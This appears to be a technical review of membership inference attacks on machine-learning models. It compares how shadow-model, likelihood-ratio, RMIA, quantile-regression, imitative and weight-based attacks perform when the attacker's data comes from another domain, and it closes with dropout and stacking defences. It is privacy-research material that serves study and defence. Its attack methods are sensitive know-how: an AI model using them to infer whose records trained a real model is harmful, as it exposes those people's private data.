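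In-domain shadow data would hardly help against the second target, because confidence scores for real members and non-members overlap almost completely, even though a threshold between 0.997 and 0.998 would separate these two images. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) measured an MNIST model's confidence on correctly classified digits. The average was 99.81% for training images and 99.75% for test images, with standard deviations of more than two percentage points.

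The attack can also fail when the target does leak information. If the target gives most members a confidence of 0.999 and most non-members 0.95, the two groups are easy to separate, but the rule from SVHN has a threshold of 0.9 and labels both as members. The attack's accuracy would be about 50%, while its AUC could be high, because AUC depends only on how the attack ranks the records. An evaluator should therefore report both. An attacker who suspects this problem can reduce the shadow model's overfitting by training it for less time, but has to guess how closely it then matches the target.

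### Why a target that generalises well leaks little

When a test contains equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of any membership attack is

accuracy = ½ + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2

Consider the simple rule of guessing "member" whenever the target classifies a record correctly. Its true-positive rate is the target's training accuracy, and its false-positive rate is the target's test accuracy. This gives

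accuracy = ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

For a target with 99.9% training accuracy and 99.0% test accuracy, the rule is right 50.45% of the time. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) also describes this baseline's success as directly reflecting the gap between training and test accuracy.

A better attack can beat this rule, but the first formula still limits what shadow data can achieve. The shadow data determines which of the target's outputs the attacker treats as signs of membership, but it doesn't change those outputs. If the target returns nearly the same outputs for members and non-members, any rule based only on those outputs will have almost equal true-positive and false-positive rates, whether the attacker learned it from SVHN, newsgroup posts or MNIST itself.

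Rezaei and Liu tested this with an unusually well-equipped attacker, who had full access to the model's internals and knew the membership status of up to 80% of the records. Their MNIST model had a training accuracy of 99.74% and a test accuracy of 99.05%. The best attack using the model's posteriors was right 50.04% of the time, and the simple correctness rule was right 50.07% of the time. The formula predicts 50.35%, so both were as close to guessing as expected.

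The gap in accuracy can still understate the leak, because training keeps raising the model's confidence on a record even after the model classifies it correctly. Suppose a model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.999 on members and 0.95 on non-members. It classifies all of them correctly, so the accuracy gap is zero. But the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is about 0.001 for members and 0.051 for non-members, or about 50 times higher for non-members.

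*Membership-Doctor* reports that the attack on a CIFAR-10 model continued to improve after the accuracy gap had levelled off at about 30 percentage points, which happened after 40 passes through the training data. The paper also measured the difference between members and non-members in the entropy of the posteriors, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability across classes. On CIFAR-10, this difference had a correlation of 0.991 with attack accuracy, compared with 0.756 for the accuracy gap.

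*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) reports a similarly strong relationship between the ratio of test loss to training loss and the success of a likelihood-ratio attack, which compares the target model with up to 256 in-domain shadow models. A defender can compute these measures without running an attack. They are a better first check than the accuracy gap, but because they are averages, they can miss a few unusual records that remain exposed.

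### Results across unrelated datasets

Salem and colleagues trained shadow models on each of twelve datasets and attacked targets trained on the others. The datasets came from eight sources, one of which, a collection of shopping records called Purchase, came in five versions with between 2 and 100 classes. The following table shows the individually reported results. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, given that the tests contained equal numbers of members and non-members.

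| Target's data | Shadow data | Precision and recall | With in-domain shadow data | Non-members wrongly labelled members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Faces of 19 people | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Newsgroup posts | 0.94, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.95 | 6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Purchase, 10 classes | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.88, 0.86 | 7% |
| Purchase, 100 classes (Google) | Location records | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.89 | 20% |
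| Location records (Google) | Purchase, 100 classes | 0.87, 0.82 | 0.89, 0.86 | 12% |

In the two rows marked "Google", both the target and the shadow model came from Google's commercial prediction service, which didn't let customers choose the type of model or its settings. The attack lost more performance there when the target was the shopping model. It wrongly labelled about 20% of non-members as members, compared with 10% for the in-domain attack.

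Surprisingly, shopping records worked better than newsgroup posts against the newsgroup model. The shadow model trained on shopping records may have matched the target's degree of overfitting more closely. The difference could also be due to chance, because Salem and colleagues report a single value for each pair, with no measure of variation.

To explain why the attack transfers, they plotted the top three posteriors of members and non-members in two dimensions. Members of the CIFAR-100 and newsgroup datasets formed one cluster and non-members another, so a single boundary could separate the two groups in both datasets. The attack failed between MNIST and the ten-class version of Purchase, and the plot for that pair showed no clear clusters.

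The failed pair is weak evidence that large differences between datasets prevent the attack. The same ten-class Purchase data worked well against the newsgroup model, so an attacker can learn a useful rule from it. The failure more likely comes from MNIST, where even in-domain attacks barely beat guessing. A model trained on MNIST reveals little about membership, whether it is the target or the shadow model. An attacker may therefore do better with a dataset on which models overfit about as much as the target does than with one that more closely resembles the target's data.

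The type of model can matter more than the data. Salem and colleagues got poor results when they attacked a neural network using a different type of classifier as the shadow model, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees), even with in-domain data. They solved this by training several types of classifier and using their combined outputs to train one attack model. Differences between neural networks matter less. In *Membership-Doctor*, changing the shadow model from a 34-layer network to an 18-layer one lowered attack accuracy from 95.4% to 94.7%.

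### Doing without the shadow model

Salem and colleagues also tested an attack with no shadow model. The attacker queries the target with the record and guesses "member" if the highest posterior is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker sends the target 1,000 random inputs, such as images with random pixel values, and assumes that the target's posteriors for them resemble its posteriors for non-members. Setting the threshold so that 10% of these inputs exceeded it worked well for most of the datasets.

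On several datasets, the highest posterior alone separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.8. With the threshold chosen from random inputs, precision and recall were only slightly lower than for the attacks with shadow models, and precision fell more than recall. The comparison favoured the data transferring attack, because for each target it used the shadow dataset that gave the best result. A real attacker doesn't know which records are members and so can't tell which shadow dataset works best. The benefit of an out-of-domain shadow model over no shadow model was therefore probably smaller in these experiments than the published comparison shows.

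A confidence threshold set from random inputs can be too low. A good MNIST model may have low confidence on random noise but very high confidence on any handwritten digit, so the threshold would label nearly all digits as members. The method also did poorly on the ten-class Purchase data.

Salem and colleagues also tried one fixed threshold, such as 0.5, for every target, and found no value that worked on all datasets. The attack model in the data transferring attack is also a fixed rule, although one based on three numbers, so this result limits how independent of the data that attack can be.

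### Later transfer tests

*Membership-Doctor* repeated the test with larger networks. An attack on a CIFAR-100 model was 96.0% accurate with in-domain shadow data and 95.8% accurate with photographs of 80 kinds of scene. Both datasets contain colour photographs of the same size, but their classes differ. The similar accuracy supports the claim that the shadow data doesn't need to share the target's classes.

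In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a different attack transfers. In their scenario, a company deletes a person's record and retrains its model without it. An attacker who can query both versions compares their posteriors for a record to work out whether it was deleted. The attacker learns how deletion changes the posteriors by training pairs of shadow models, one with a record and one without it.

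This attack also lost little when the shadow data came from another source:

| Type of model | Shadow and target data | AUC, comparing both versions | AUC, ordinary attack on one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | New York, New York | 0.944 | 0.491 |
| Decision tree | New York, Los Angeles | 0.931 | 0.503 |
| DenseNet image network | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.630 |
| DenseNet image network | CIFAR-10, STL10 | 0.813 | 0.621 |

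These mismatches are mild, because the two city datasets have the same number of features and classes, and CIFAR-10 and STL10 both contain small colour photographs in ten classes. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the attack works when the attacker's data is entirely unrelated.

Good generalisation offers less protection when the attacker can see two versions of a model. On US census data, Chen and colleagues attacked a decision tree whose training accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points above its test accuracy. The ordinary attack, which uses one version, was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.497, but comparing the two versions raised the AUC to 0.882. On the MNIST model, even comparing versions gave an AUC of only 0.511. Both tests used in-domain shadow data.

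### How much depends on overfitting

The strongest transfer results come from targets that had memorised their training data and generalised poorly. The CIFAR-100 model of Salem and colleagues classified only 22% of test images correctly, 78 percentage points below its training accuracy. According to the formula above, guessing "member" for every correctly classified image and "non-member" for the rest would be right 89% of the time. The shadow-model attack was right about 95% of the time, so this rule, which needs the true class but no shadow data, would provide most of the attack's advantage over random guessing.

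The targets in *Membership-Doctor* were similar. Its CIFAR-100 models averaged 100% accuracy on training images and 32.5% on test images, partly because each trained on only 10,000 images. For the correctness rule, the formula predicts an accuracy of 83.8%, which matches the measured accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was 69.3%, the predicted and measured accuracies were both 65.3%.

Salem and colleagues recognised that the attack's success is linked to overfitting. On the census data, where the gap between training and test accuracy was only two percentage points, their in-domain attack had a precision and recall of about 0.5. The attack improved steadily as they trained models on the location and shopping data for longer. But they demonstrated successful transfer mainly on targets that were already easy to attack, so their results don't show how much a domain mismatch weakens the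 attack when the membership signal is faint. That case is more relevant because models that perform well on new data usually have a smaller gap. In *Membership-Doctor*, randomly altering the training images, a standard way to improve generalisation, raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 69.3% to 85.2% and reduced the best attack's accuracy from 82.8% to 59.9%, even with in-domain shadow data.

Average scores also hide which records the attack gets wrong. Rezaei and Liu attacked a CIFAR-100 model and obtained a precision of 91.9% and a recall of 86.9%, which look excellent. But their test contained five members for every non-member, and the attack had wrongly labelled 38.9% of the non-members as members. They then separated the non-members by whether the target had classified them correctly:

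| Non-members | Wrongly labelled members |
|---|---|
| Classified correctly by the target | 83.1% |
| Misclassified by the target | 2.0% |

The attack mostly detected whether the target had misclassified an image. This works when the target misclassifies most new images, but it works less well against a good model, which classifies most of them correctly and with high confidence.

The same concern applies to the data transferring attack, which relies entirely on the target's confidence. With faces as shadow data, the attack wrongly labelled about 5% of CIFAR-100 non-members as members, and the target classified only 22% of the non-members correctly. If all the attack's errors were among those correctly classified non-members, their false-positive rate would be about 23%. The published precision and recall are not enough to check this, and Salem and colleagues did not report the true-positive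 rate at a low false-positive rate. An evaluator repeating the experiment should report that rate, give separate results for correctly classified records, and draw the non-members from the target's own distribution.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the cross-domain experiments of Salem and colleagues on well-trained image classifiers. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Among other attacks, it tests the version with in-domain shadow data on large image models trained first on a general collection of photographs and then on a small specialised dataset. Most attacks based on confidence scores, including those with shadow models, became less effective as the number of training examples per class increased. A model adapted to a small private dataset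 may therefore still be exposed, but the study doesn't show whether unrelated shadow data would be enough to attack it.

Other recent results are less favourable to the attacker. For the CINIC-10 split by origin described earlier, *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* reports AUCs between 0.499 and 0.506 for four attacks, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 when the shadow data matched the target's. The attacks failed even though the shadow and target data were both small photographs of the same classes.

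This doesn't directly contradict *ML-Leaks*, because none of the four attacks relies only on sorted posteriors. Three compare the target with shadow models on the same record. The fourth, the loss trajectory attack, trains new models to imitate the target and the shadow model, and records how the loss on each record changes during that training. The imitation may be worse when the attacker's data differs from the target's. The membership signal was also weak before the mismatch was introduced, unlike in the early experiments.

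In the paper, combining several runs of all four attacks gave an AUC of about 0.78 under the mismatch. Each attack alone was no better than guessing, and it is not obvious how they could do so well together, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The best recent evidence for a signal that carries over between domains comes from language models. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) studied models that were trained on general text and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on a smaller collection. Their attack compares the fine-tuned target with its original version, word by word, and a classifier uses this comparison to decide whether a passage was in the smaller collection. They trained the classifier on models they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew which passages were members.

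They varied the number of combinations of model and dataset from which the classifier learned, while keeping the total number of examples at 18,000:

| Combinations used for training | AUC on new combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.796 |
| 30 | 0.860 |

With one combination, the AUC was 0.998 on new passages from that same combination, so the classifier had learned much that applied only there. With 30 combinations, the AUC was almost the same on familiar and new ones. This suggests that an attacker could improve the data transferring attack, which learns from one shadow dataset at a time, by training shadow models on many unrelated datasets and pooling their outputs. This approach has not been tested on image classifiers.

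With 30 combinations and 540,000 examples, the classifier reached an average AUC of 0.908 on seven new models of the same general design. All its training data was ordinary text, but the tests also included computer code. Averaging the published results for the seven models gives the following:

| Test data | AUC of the trained classifier | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | AUC of a hand-designed attack |
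|---|---|---|---|
| Three text datasets | 0.927 | 45% | 0.904 |
| Computer code | 0.851 | 15% | 0.834 |

The AUC for code is still high, but at a 1% false positive rate the attack finds only a third as many members. Tests that report only average measures would miss most of this loss. The hand-designed attack, which does not learn from other datasets, also does worse on code, so code may simply be harder to attack, and the domain mismatch may explain little of the drop.

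This attacker also has more information than the one in *ML-Leaks*. Ilić and colleagues assume access to the target model as it was before fine-tuning and to its scores for every word in its vocabulary, which is realistic for openly published models but not for most commercial services. Comparing the two versions shows how fine-tuning changed the model's response to each passage. An attacker with only the posteriors of an MNIST model has no earlier version to compare against, and can't easily tell a digit the model memorised from one that is easy to classify without having been in the training data.

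## Membership attacks calibrated for each record, and what a domain mismatch does to them

Some membership attacks compare the target model's confidence on a record with that of shadow models on the same record, and treat only the target's extra confidence as a sign of membership. If the shadow models were trained on data from another domain, this correction can make the attack perform worse than it would with no correction.

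### The likelihood-ratio attack

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). They first showed why a single loss threshold for all records works poorly. Against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, an attack that labels every low-loss record a member was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where this attack is most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, because a very low loss often means only that the image is easy.

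LiRA replaces the probability p of the correct class with its log-odds:

φ(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. This spreads out the values that crowd together near 1, and the log-odds that different models give one record roughly follow a bell curve. To test a record, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw many random training sets from the available data and add the record to half of them.
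2. Train a shadow model on each set. Half are "in" models, which trained on the record, and half are "out" models, which did not.
3. Compute each shadow model's log-odds for the record, then the mean μ and variance σ² of each group.
4. Query the target for its log-odds φ on the record, and compare how well the value fits the two groups.

The score is the ratio of two Gaussian densities:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

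Suppose the target's log-odds are 6, the "in" models average 8, the "out" models average 5, and both standard deviations are 1. Then Λ is about 0.22, so log-odds of 6 are roughly 4.5 times as likely for a non-member as for a member.

This version requires new shadow models whenever the attacker wants to test new records. A cheaper "offline" version trains only "out" models, in advance, and measures how unusual the target's value would be for a non-member:

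Λ = 1 − Pr[ Z > φ ], where Z follows N(μ_out, σ²_out)

On CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the full version of LiRA found 8.4% of members and the offline version found 7.1%. The original shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%, and a single threshold found almost none. Average accuracy improved much less, from 59.4% with a single threshold to 63.8% with LiRA. Calibrating for each record mainly helps an attacker identify a small number of members with high confidence.

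### How mismatched shadow models mislead the attack

Suppose the target classifies a handwritten digit it never trained on with log-odds of 6, or a probability of 99.75%. (All the numbers here are invented.) The log-odds that in-domain "out" models give this digit have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The target's value is one standard deviation above the mean. About 16% of non-members score at least that far above their means, so the digit looks ordinary and Λ is 0.84.

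Shadow models trained on street-view digits are less confident on the same image, with a mean of 2 and again a standard deviation of 1. The target's value is now four standard deviations above the mean. By this estimate, a non-member would score that high about 3 times in 100,000, so Λ is 0.99997 and the attacker wrongly concludes that the digit is a member. The target is more confident because it trained on handwriting, but the attacker takes its confidence as evidence that it trained on this particular digit.

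The full version doesn't correct the error. If adding the digit to the street-view data raises the shadow models' mean from 2 to 5, the target's value of 6 is about 1,800 times as likely under the "in" curve as under the "out" curve.

The consequences depend on whether the error is the same for every record. If the shadow mean is three standard deviations too low for all of them, every score rises by three standard deviations and the ranking of the records doesn't change. An evaluator who knows the true membership labels can raise the threshold to compensate, and will see no drop in the attack's performance. A real attacker doesn't have those labels. If they set the threshold at 3.09 standard deviations, expecting a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 46% of non-members will exceed it.

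If the error varies between records, the ranking changes too, and no threshold can repair it:

| Record | Target's log-odds | In-domain shadow mean | Standard deviations above it | Out-of-domain shadow mean | Standard deviations above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Member | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Although the member scores higher than the non-member with in-domain shadow models, it scores lower with out-of-domain ones because the non-member's handwriting happens to look less like a printed house number.

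For SVHN and MNIST, the errors would probably be large and uneven. In Ganin and Lempitsky's test, a classifier trained on SVHN misclassified about four in ten MNIST digits. When a shadow model misclassifies a digit, its log-odds for the correct label are below zero, so almost any competent MNIST classifier would appear to have memorised that digit.

Published tests generally use the threshold that gives the stated false-positive rate on the test records. They therefore measure how much a domain mismatch damages the ranking of records, but not how hard it is for an attacker to choose a threshold.

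### Swapping CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures

Most recent tests of domain mismatch use CINIC-10, because its two sources, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, cover the same ten classes. Carlini and colleagues trained a target model on the CIFAR-10 pictures and 128 "out" models on the ImageNet pictures, with 50,000 images per model. LiRA identified fewer members at low false-positive rates than it did with matching data. In a separate comparison, LiRA performed equally well whether the shadow data overlapped with the target's training data or only came from the same distribution, so the drop comes from the change of source.

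Surprisingly, the AUC was much higher with the mismatch, and Carlini and colleagues did not explain why. The choice of non-members could account for it. If the non-members included ImageNet pictures, the shadow models would be more confident on those pictures than the target model would be, and the attack could reject them by their origin alone, raising the AUC. The CIFAR-10 non-members would still look like members, which would explain why the attack did worse at low false-positive rates.

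The CINIC-10 test described earlier, from *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ran in the opposite direction, with a target trained on ImageNet pictures. Members and non-members both came from the ImageNet part, so the attacks could not succeed by recognising which source a picture came from. In the table below, the reference attack counts how many shadow models have a higher loss on the record than the target, and difficulty calibration subtracts a shadow model's loss from the target's.

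| Attack | AUC, matching data | AUC, mismatch | Members found at 0.1% false positives, matching data | Same, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trajectory | 0.673 | 0.501 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Reference attack | 0.615 | 0.506 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| LiRA, 20 shadow models | 0.601 | 0.505 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Difficulty calibration | 0.623 | 0.499 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Finding 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is no better than guessing, but the mismatch may not be the only reason. In the matching test, the target trained on a mixture of both sources, so the two columns describe different targets. The paper doesn't report an attack on the ImageNet target with ImageNet shadow data, which would show how much that target leaks without a mismatch.

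Miscalibration would not normally make an attack fail completely. Subtracting a poor estimate of difficulty adds noise to the target's loss, but some of the difference between members and non-members should remain. An AUC of 0.50 for difficulty calibration therefore suggests that either the noise hid this difference or this target leaked little. Running the simple loss-threshold attack, which needs no shadow model, would help to distinguish these explanations.

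Another weakness of the combined attack, which reached an AUC of about 0.78 in this test, is that the paper set each run's threshold using the true membership labels before combining the runs. An attacker without those labels would have to estimate the thresholds from the mismatched shadow models.

### RMIA

RMIA, which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri proposed in 2023, divides the target model's probability for a record's correct class by the average probability from the shadow models, which they call reference models. It computes the same ratio for many other records from the population. The score is the share of those records whose ratios are lower than the tested record's, usually by some margin. The researchers intended this comparison to reduce the number of shadow models needed.

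A domain mismatch can distort this score through both the reference models and the comparison records. In the example above, replacing in-domain reference models with street-view ones raises the non-member's ratio from about 1.00 (0.9975 / 0.993) to about 1.13 (0.9975 / 0.88). If the comparison records are also street-view digits, their ratios are likely to be low, because the reference models were trained on such images and the target wasn't. For example, a target probability of 0.40 and a reference average of 0.95 give a ratio of 0.42. Nearly any handwritten digit would then have a higher ratio than nearly every comparison record, whether or not it was in the target's training data.

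*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* tested RMIA when the attacker had no examples of one class for training reference models. Although the researchers let RMIA use records of the missing class for comparison, it often did worse than LiRA at a false-positive rate of 1%. The reference models gave the missing class almost no probability, so dividing by their average produced very large ratios for both members and non-members.

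### Learning thresholds from the target's own scores

The same paper compared these attacks with quantile regression, which uses no shadow models. The attacker queries the target model with records it was not trained on, and uses their scores to train a separate model. Given a record, this second model predicts the score that only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed. The attacker calls the record a member if its score on the target is above that threshold.

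To learn such thresholds, the attacker minimises the pinball loss. For a predicted threshold q and an actual score s, it is

loss = max{ α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q) }

With α = 0.01, setting the threshold one unit too low adds 99 times as much to the loss as setting it one unit too high. The best prediction is therefore the value that 1% of comparable non-members exceed. Because this loss is hard to minimise, the researchers instead trained their network to predict a mean and variance for each record and derived the threshold from those.

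The score is the gap between the target model's two highest logits, which are its outputs before conversion to probabilities. An attacker who sees only posteriors can compute the same gap by subtracting the logarithms of the two highest posteriors. The score doesn't involve the true class, so the attack can handle a class that its training data lacked.

In the main experiment, the researchers removed one class at a time from the attacker's data and tested only records of that class. They used 16 shadow models for LiRA and grouped the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones. On average across these 20 classes, LiRA found 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, barely better than guessing, while quantile regression found 3.8%. For one class, quantile regression found 11 times as many members as the shadow-model attacks. That ratio is less reliable than the average over all 20 classes,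 because each class had only 500 non-members and a rate of 1% allows just five false positives.

Quantile regression had a small advantage over RMIA on CINIC-10. In tests with 10% of the classes missing, it found up to twice as many members as RMIA on Texas hospital records and up to six times as many on newsgroup posts. The AUC results were less consistent, and RMIA scored higher on one of the image datasets, so the advantage of quantile regression lies mainly at low false-positive rates.

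The largest test used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When the attacker lacked data for 100 to 900 of them, quantile regression still found about 3.8% of members from the missing classes at a false-positive rate of 1%. With data from every class, it found 9.0% of members overall.

### When learned thresholds carry over

The paper also proves a condition under which the thresholds keep their intended false-positive rate on a new population. Let φ(x) now stand for the list of features that the threshold model extracts from a record x, and let the threshold be a weighted sum of these features. Let P be the population that the attacker sampled and Q the one they want to attack. The guarantee carries over if some fixed vector v satisfies

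density under Q / density under P = v · φ(x)

for every combination of features and score that occurs in Q. In other words, a weighted sum of the features must describe how much more common each kind of record is in the new population.

This condition is demanding because it requires every kind of record in Q that the features can distinguish to occur in P as well. It also requires non-members with the same features to have the same distribution of scores in both populations, because the right-hand side doesn't contain the score. Both requirements can nearly hold when a class of photographs is missing, since fur, wheels and backgrounds also appear in other classes. The researchers checked the condition approximately and found that it held best on ImageNet and worst on CINIC-10, which matches how well the attack did, but they reduced the features to two dimensions, so this is only rough support.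 The theorem also doesn't cover how many members the attack finds.

If the target was trained on MNIST, street-view digits would probably violate the second requirement. The target never trained on photographs, so its confidence on a house-number 7 may be low even when the threshold model extracts the same "7-like" features as from a handwritten 7. The attacker would then learn thresholds that are too low for handwriting and classify many non-members as members. Using the target's own scores solves the problem of a shadow model that lacks a class, but it doesn't make scores on one kind of image valid for another.

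### Training the shadow models to imitate the target

The imitative attack of Du and colleagues also uses the target's outputs, but keeps the shadow models. It first trains "out" models to reproduce the target's posteriors on the attacker's data. The loss is a weighted sum of squared differences between the log probabilities of the target and the "out" model. With ten classes, the true class and the most likely wrong class each have about four times the weight of any other class, because the gap between these two is later used to infer membership.

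The attacker then continues training each copy on 100 records per class on which the target's loss is lowest, this time with their true labels. This produces "in" models for those records, which serve as stand-ins for members of the same class. With s for the target's score on the tested record, and m_out and m_in for the average scores from the two groups, the attack computes

Λ = (s − m_out)² − (s − m_in)²

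A positive value means the target's score is closer to the "in" average. Du and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 with in-domain data and no advance access to the tested records. Using ten imitative models, it identified 3.42% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA identified 0.94% and RMIA 0.83%.

To test the effect of a mismatch, Du and colleagues repeated the setup of Carlini and colleagues with a CIFAR-10 target and gave the attacker ImageNet pictures. The share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell noticeably, while average accuracy held up better. Du and colleagues attribute the loss to compounding errors, because both the copies and the stand-in records become less representative of the target's data.

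In the running example, suppose that with in-domain data the "out" average for the non-member is 5 and the stand-ins average 8. The target's score of 6 gives Λ = 1 − 4 = −3, which correctly indicates a non-member. If the attacker's data is from another domain, the copies may match the target closely on that data but not on handwriting, because imitation only constrains a copy on the inputs the attacker used to train it. If the "out" average is then 2 and the stand-ins average 7, Λ = 16 − 1 = 15, which wrongly indicates a member, the same mistake LiRA makes.

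### A mixed pool of records

Some attackers have a large collection that contains the training data and many other records. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, tested this case with a pool of 50,000 images, 30,000 from the target's distribution and 20,000 from another dataset. The target trained on 25,000 of the in-domain images. Each reference model trained on a random half of the pool, so about 60% of its images were in-domain.

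The researchers also varied two other assumptions. In one test, the attacker used the wrong batch size, learning rate, weight decay and number of training passes. In the other, the attacker wrongly assumed that half of the pool were members. The table shows the share of members found on CINIC-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

| Attack | All assumptions hold | Wrong training settings | Mixed pool | Wrong share of members | All three wrong |
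|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 7.59% | 5.81% | 3.73% | 5.70% | 2.27% |
| Reference attack | 4.62% | 1.62% | 3.27% | 2.42% | 0.31% |
| RMIA | 0.24% | 0.92% | 0.28% | 0.34% | 0.15% |
| ImpMIA | 3.67% | 3.67% | 3.28% | 5.19% | 5.32% |

LiRA lost about half of its detections with the mixed pool, which was only a partial mismatch, and about a quarter with the wrong training settings. Part of the loss with the mixed pool may come from the test records, because four in five of its non-members came from the other dataset. The RMIA results are weak evidence about that attack's robustness, because it barely worked even when all the assumptions held. Golbari and colleagues suggest that the way they trained the target suited RMIA poorly. Small differences in the table also mean little, because 25,000 non-members allow only two or three false positives at this rate, although the figures are averages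 over five targets.

ImpMIA, the attack that the paper proposes, lost only about a tenth of its detections with the mixed pool. It trains no reference models and works directly on the target's weights. According to a theory of how neural networks learn, training tends to end with weights θ that are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from the training records:

θ ≈ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λ_M g_M

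Each g is the gradient of one record's margin, which shows how changing the weights would widen the gap between the correct class and its closest rival. The attacker can compute g for each of M candidate records, then search for the coefficients λ that best reproduce the target's weights. Records with large coefficients are probably members. Non-members from another domain do little harm to the attack, because they contributed nothing to the target's weights.

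This attacker needs much more access than the others in this section. They must have the target's weights, as with an openly published model, and a pool that includes at least part of the target's training data. The attack remains competitive when the pool covers only 10% of that data, but it is strongest at high coverage. It avoids the calibration problem, but someone who has only SVHN and a query interface cannot use it.

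### Wrong architecture, optimiser or augmentation

An attacker who lacks in-domain data often doesn't know how the owner trained the target model either. Carlini and colleagues isolated the effect of not knowing the training method. They used 64 shadow models, kept the data in-domain, and changed one property at a time.

To test the effect of architecture, they used six networks from two families. Shadow models worked best when their architecture matched the target's exactly, but a similar network, such as a narrower version of the same design, worked almost as well. They also attacked public CIFAR-10 models that they had not trained. Against a 34-layer network, the attack found about 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% with matching shadow models, and about 4% with 18-layer or 50-layer ones.

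Switching between three common optimisers, the methods that adjust a network's weights during training, had minimal effect. Augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of each image, mattered most. LiRA also queries the target with such copies, because the target may have trained on them. In a test where the attacker knew the augmentation, adding mirrored and shifted copies to the queries raised the share of members found from 5.6% to 8.4%. An attacker who guesses the augmentation wrong loses some of this gain, and their shadow models also overfit to a different degree than the target.

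Du and colleagues likewise found that their attack got only slightly worse when the architecture didn't match the target's, but noticeably worse when the data didn't. A network with a different architecture usually still learns which handwritten digits are hard if it trains on handwriting, whereas one trained on house numbers can't learn this even if its architecture matches perfectly.

### Which signals survive

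In most of these tests, the mismatch weakened the attack more at low false-positive rates than on average. We would expect this if the shadow models no longer provided useful information about individual records. The attack would then rely on the target's overall tendency to be more confident on members, which gives reasonable average accuracy but identifies few members reliably. The data transferring attack relies on the same tendency. In the unseen-class tests, LiRA did about as well as a single loss threshold and often worse. Only the test with ImageNet targets showed no remaining signal.

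Strongly memorised records may be an exception. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* added 300 deliberately mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 training set, and repeated runs of LiRA together found nearly all of them. A reasonably accurate shadow model trained without a given picture of a ship will give the label "frog" a low probability, so a target that is confident in that label has almost certainly trained on the picture. The paper's shadow data was in-domain, but ImageNet pictures should work nearly as well here, because a model trained on them also recognises ships. SVHN shadow data would be less useful against an MNIST target, because models trained on SVHN also give low probabilities to the correct labels of many ordinary MNIST digits.

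Building the reference from the target helps only as far as the attacker can query the target with suitable records. Imitation and quantile regression both learn how the target behaves on the attacker's data, and the attacker must still assume that it behaves similarly on other records. A small in-domain sample may therefore be more useful than a large out-of-domain one. In the ImageNet tests, quantile regression found 3.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% with ten images per class, and 9.0% with about 400. An attacker targeting a digit classifier could even write some digits by hand. These would be known non-members, so their scores would show whether the shadow models' estimates are systematically too low. The attacker could then correct the threshold, but not the errors that differ from one digit to the next.

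## Defences for training records, tested against an out-of-domain attacker

Salem and colleagues proposed two defences, dropout and model stacking, in the paper that introduced the data transferring attack. They tested both against an attacker with in-domain shadow data and against one with no shadow model, but left out the out-of-domain attacker "to conserve space". No later study seems to have run the missing test, and the defences published in 2025 and 2026 also appear not to have been tested with shadow data from another domain. Defenders therefore have to judge most defences by how well they work against other attackers. Differential privacy is the exception, because its guarantee covers every attacker, whatever data they hold.

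### Dropout and model stacking

Both defences are meant to reduce overfitting, which gives the attack most of its signal. Dropout switches off a random share of a neural network's connections at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual records. Salem and colleagues switched off half the connections in the input layer and the hidden layer.

Model stacking also works for other types of classifier. The defender splits the training data into three parts and trains one model on each, so a record that one model has memorised is new to the other two. In the tests, the first model was a neural network and the second a random forest. The third, a logistic regression, took the posteriors of the other two as its input and made the final prediction.

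The in-domain attacker knew which defence the target used and trained the shadow model with the same defence. On CIFAR-100, dropout reduced the attack's precision from 0.95 to 0.61 and its recall from 0.95 to 0.60. The test contained equal numbers of members and non-members, so the attack must have labelled about 38% of non-members as members, up from 5% without dropout. The target's test accuracy fell only from 22% to 21%. On shopping records in 100 classes, precision fell from 0.89 to 0.64 and recall from 0.86 to 0.63. Dropout had almost no effect on the attack on newsgroup posts, but stacking lowered both measures there by 28%.

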